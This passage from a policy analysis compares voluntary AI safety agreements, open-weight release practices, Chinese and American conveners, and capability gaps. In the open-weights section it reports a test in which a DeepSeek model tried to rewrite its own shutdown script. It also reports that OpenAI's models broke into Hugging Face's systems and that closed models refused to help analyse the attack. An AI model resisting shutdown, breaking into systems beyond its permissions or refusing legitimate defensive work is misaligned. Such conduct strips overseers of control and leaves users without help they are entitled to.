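Several similar agreements can still do harm if companies have to guess which one their rivals take seriously. In the two-company stag hunt, A takes care only if it is more than 67% sure that B will. Suppose A is 90% sure that B will take care if they both take the same agreement seriously, and 50% sure otherwise. With two agreements that B is equally likely to take seriously, A is 70% sure and takes care, but with three, A is only 63% sure and rushes. This isn't a problem for companies that follow all the agreements, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could, since the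 three efforts have no obvious conflicts.

A bigger harm would be a delay to legislation, if lawmakers came to think the industry had dealt with the problem. There is little sign of this so far. According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress now has three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

So far, duplication best describes the pattern for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is reasonable to suspect Meta of forum shopping. A useful division of labour is still possible, but it depends on an authority that doesn't yet exist.

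### What would tell them apart

The next few months should provide better evidence:

| What to look for | Forum shopping | Division of labour | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditors that companies hire | Lenient ones, with little access | Ones that will follow the authority's standards | Ones already working for the company |
| The January internal standards | Weaker than the company's existing framework | Easy to combine with the authority's standards | Much the same as the existing framework |
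| Meta's response if the authority invites it | It refuses and points to the accord | It joins or adopts the common standards | It adopts only the parts it already follows |

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the companies publish enough detail. A company could meet the deadline by announcing that it has hired "an external auditor" without naming the firm or describing its access, but then nobody could tell which explanation was right. The existing frameworks are a useful baseline because they show what each company had promised before any of the three conveners got involved.

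If Meta rejected the authority's standards, it might be because they were strict or because three competitors had written them. The second explanation would be more likely if Meta accepted equally strict standards from CAISI.

New laws could change the purpose of the three efforts. Two bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations assess models, and the planned authority might then certify those organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, leaving the authority with less to do.

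Another convener may join. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in January 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the group's summit in Manchester. The king has asked for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the Dumfries House Principles. If Burnham's officials turn the principles into specific duties, companies that welcomed them in December may be slower to accept those duties.

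## Open-weight developers and who gets invited

The companies that signed the White House accord are all American, as are the founders of the planned standards authority. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that had no reported part in either effort. Even if a convener invited those companies, many of the usual safety promises wouldn't work for their models.

### Why the usual promises fit badly

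A company that runs a model only on its own servers keeps control of it after release. It can watch for suspicious requests, ban a user, fix a flaw or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do these things only for people who use its own service:

| Promise | Does it work for published weights? |
|---|---|
| Monitor use and block misuse | No, because the developer can't see what other people's copies do |
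| Withdraw or fix a dangerous model | No, because old copies stay in circulation |
| Keep safeguards in place | No, because users can remove them |
| Protect the weights from thieves | Only until the release |
| Test for dangers before release | Yes, if the tests include versions without safeguards |
| Release in stages | Yes, with the weights last |
| Withhold the weights of models above a set level of danger | Yes |

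Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the provider's filters and lose the protection they provide. In a test in late November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, but users can often remove them by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it a little more on their own examples. Researchers are working on models that resist this and on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues it is far too early to dismiss them.

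The early agreements largely avoided the subject of open-weight models. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the 2023 White House announcement didn't mention open-sourcing models or set any principles for deciding whether to release one.

### Promises that do fit

Promises about open weights work only if they apply before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening a model only when credible evidence shows that the developer can reduce the model's risks effectively. That means testing what the model could do once someone has removed its safeguards. A developer can do this by fine-tuning its own model to be as harmful as possible.

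Staged release gives a developer time to find flaws that testing missed. The developer might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to a few trusted researchers, and finally publish them. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw that testing misses, and three months of use on the developer's servers would reveal 70% of these flaws. If the developer withholds the weights of models with known flaws, the share of published models with a serious flaw falls from 10% to about 3%. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

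DeepSeek adopted a version of this approach on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page policy on severe risks. A model now needs one approval for use in DeepSeek's own service and another for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that the policy restricts releasing weights under certain conditions.

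The comparison with existing downloads makes sense because a model adds little danger if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer relied on such comparisons alone, the limit could gradually rise. If each new release could be 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be 63% more dangerous than the original model. A shared, fixed threshold would prevent this. It would also stop developers from using one careless release to justify equally dangerous releases of their own.

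### Who signed what

Eight companies that publish at least some weights have very different records:

| Company | Country | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, first list (2024) | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | US | Yes | Yes, from 2025 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | France | No | Yes | No | No |
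| Zhipu | China | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot | China | No | No | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral also signed the EU code, which Meta refused to sign. Britain and South Korea were the only conveners outside China known to have signed up Chinese developers. Zhipu was on the UK government's original list of signatories in May 2024, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia.

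Signing didn't always lead to action. Meta, Nvidia and Amazon were on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks, but Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were not. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, ranked Mistral last in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). DeepSeek and xAI also got failing grades, while Meta rose to fourth place. Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and xAI sells access to closed models, so neither signing nor release policy reliably shows how careful a company is.

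A company's release policy can also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had published the weights of a smaller model in August 2026 but hadn't said whether it would release those of Muse Wonder, which it described as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. It therefore makes more sense for an agreement to set rules for each model than to classify whole companies as open or closed.

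### How American conveners treat open weights

The US government has left open-weight models out of at least one of its voluntary schemes. In August 2026 the White House showed leading developers a plan for testing new models before release. The plan applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to unnamed sources in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It might later cover open-weight models if their abilities improve greatly.

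The exemption gives developers a reason to choose the less reversible kind of release, because a company can avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had been under pressure to join the government's review programme since at least June, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models. The exemption would cover any model whose weights Meta published.

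The EU does roughly the opposite. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The September accord includes Meta and Nvidia and has no reported exemption for open weights. ifeng's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) describes controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Nvidia can apply these controls to models on its own servers, but not to copies that other people run.

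The planned standards authority will probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round. 李 reports that the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

### China's own conveners

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments convened by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry group that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu were among them. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises:

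- Set up safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life.
- Test models before releasing or updating them.
- Protect training data and users' data.
- Secure the hardware and software that models run on.
- Disclose safety measures and what models can and can't do.
- Research the risks of new uses, such as AI agents and robots.

Under the first promise, companies also agree to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". No other agreement in the table is known to include such a direct commitment on open-source safety, but the text doesn't explain which measures are appropriate, and it has no deadlines or penalties.

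In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text because the two are so similar. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define intolerable risks and say what they would do if a model reached them, while the Chinese signatories promised only "realistic safety risk baselines".

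The two lists give some evidence that the convener's identity affects who joins. The organizers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Seven months later, a Chinese convener got seventeen signatures for a similar text. The lack of red lines in the Chinese text and the extra time may also have helped. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese text and joined the Seoul commitments two months later, so a domestic agreement may have made the foreign one easier to accept.

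Chinese companies also have a reason to sign that has little to do with reputation. Singer notes that the alliance's pledges in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that takes part early may therefore be able to influence a future law, much like the American companies that signed the White House accord.

Little is publicly known about what the signatories did next. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the alliance held a second round of commitments in July 2025, without DeepSeek, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them. DeepSeek released its risk policy two years after promising to disclose its safety measures. The policy refers to dangers listed in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so outside researchers seem to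 have had some influence on it.

Other Chinese conveners have been active too:

- In February 2025, several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment.
- In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents should handle personal data, as TechNode reported in *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).
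- The same month, countries signed an agreement on a global AI organisation, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). China had proposed such an organisation a year earlier.
- In November 2026, a research institute under the industry ministry led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in launching another pact on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures.

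About half of the November measures mainly promote growth, for example by making agents from different companies work together and spreading their use in industry. The Indian government's commitments had a similar mix of safety and development.

Beijing can stop a release as well as convene developers. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* that officials evidently didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models also give China influence, because developers around the world build on them. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China keep its AI open* (2026). But analysts told the South China Morning Post that the policy might change as Chinese models approach the frontier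 (Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

### Who could bring in Chinese developers

The US government would find it hard to convene these companies. Within days of signing the accord, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might sanction their developers. A company has little reason to show its safety problems to a government that is considering sanctioning it.

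There are also practical obstacles. The White House doesn't plan to publish its testing framework, so even a willing Chinese developer couldn't follow it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no single American agency is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China, and that China has a similar problem. But the two governments started a dialogue on AI in May 2026, which could eventually make it politically safer for the companies to talk.

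Several other conveners have a better chance:

- Summit hosts. Britain and South Korea have already done it, and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will bring the American and Chinese governments to the same meeting.
- The European Commission. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. It has less influence over a developer whose European users run the weights themselves.
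- The China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on testing, standards and cooperation, as Tsinghua AIIG reported.
- Concordia AI. It tests models itself, so it has information of its own, which the research on mediation suggests a go-between often needs.

An American and a Chinese convener could each sign up companies from their own country, so no single convener would have to gather everyone. The two texts would set the same threshold for withholding weights and share a minimum participation rule. The Seoul and Chinese commitments are already similar enough to make this plausible, but neither sets a common threshold.

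### Are safety standards a barrier to competitors?

Open-weight developers fear that larger rivals will write rules that only large, closed companies can follow. 李 reports concern that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in its standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American developers also complained about the White House's secret testing rules.

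On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic didn't.

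Supporters also argue that open models make everyone safer. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used open models to analyse the attack because commercial closed models refused to help. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that open development "produces stronger defense" (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

The argument against exempting open-weight developers is that nobody can recall weights once they are released. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that this makes open models harder to control as they become more capable. If open-weight developers are exempt, a closed company that refuses dangerous requests may lose customers without making the public much safer, because people can get the same help from a downloaded model. The company then has less reason to keep its own promises.

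Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

Whether a standard is a barrier depends largely on its details. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion, but 10% for one that makes $100 million. A rule covering every model would favour large companies. If it covered only frontier models that cost $500 million to train, the tests would add 2% to that cost, and most small developers would be exempt.

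A standard can also exclude open models without mentioning them. If it required developers to monitor all use of their models, nobody could publish weights and comply. A limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon would treat open and closed models alike, as long as testers removed the safeguards from any model whose weights were to be published. An open model might still fail where a closed model with the same abilities would pass, but that would reflect a real difference in risk. Open-weight developers would have more reason to accept such a limit if they had helped to set it.

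### How much the absent developers matter

The harm from leaving out open-weight developers depends on how far their models are behind the best closed ones. Recent measures suggest a gap of a few months to a year:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year in some cases, according to China Daily.
- The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
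- Within a day of its launch in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for one kind of coding.

The leaderboard is the weakest of these measures, because being good at building web pages doesn't make a model good at biology. The comparisons also cover only released models, so the gap would be larger if closed developers had stronger unreleased models.

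Suppose open models are six months behind and their developers have made no promises. If the closed companies delay a model with a dangerous ability for three months, the public is protected the whole time, but if they delay it for a year, the protection lasts only six months, until an open model catches up. Safeguards against misuse of closed models also protect the public only until then. Six months could still be long enough to fix many of the software flaws that attackers might use a new model to find.

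The gap may also depend on what closed companies release. Bessent said officials had found traces of American models in Chinese ones. If Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, delaying American releases would slow those developers down too, and their absence from an agreement would matter less.

Absent developers matter even less for accidents during a company's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because a company can make such accidents less likely by securing its tests, whatever its rivals do.

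Nvidia and Meta can't substitute for the missing Chinese companies. Nvidia's largest open model in June 2026 scored 47.7 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. An agreement to withhold dangerous weights would therefore need to include at least the leading Chinese developers, but perhaps only a handful at any one time.

It is hard to know which open-weight developers to invite. DeepSeek was little known outside China until January 2025, when it released one of the world's best open models. China's AI Industry Alliance had signed it up to its safety commitments the month before, which suggests that a local convener may be better at spotting important developers early. However, Moonshot, another important Chinese developer, was not among the signatories.
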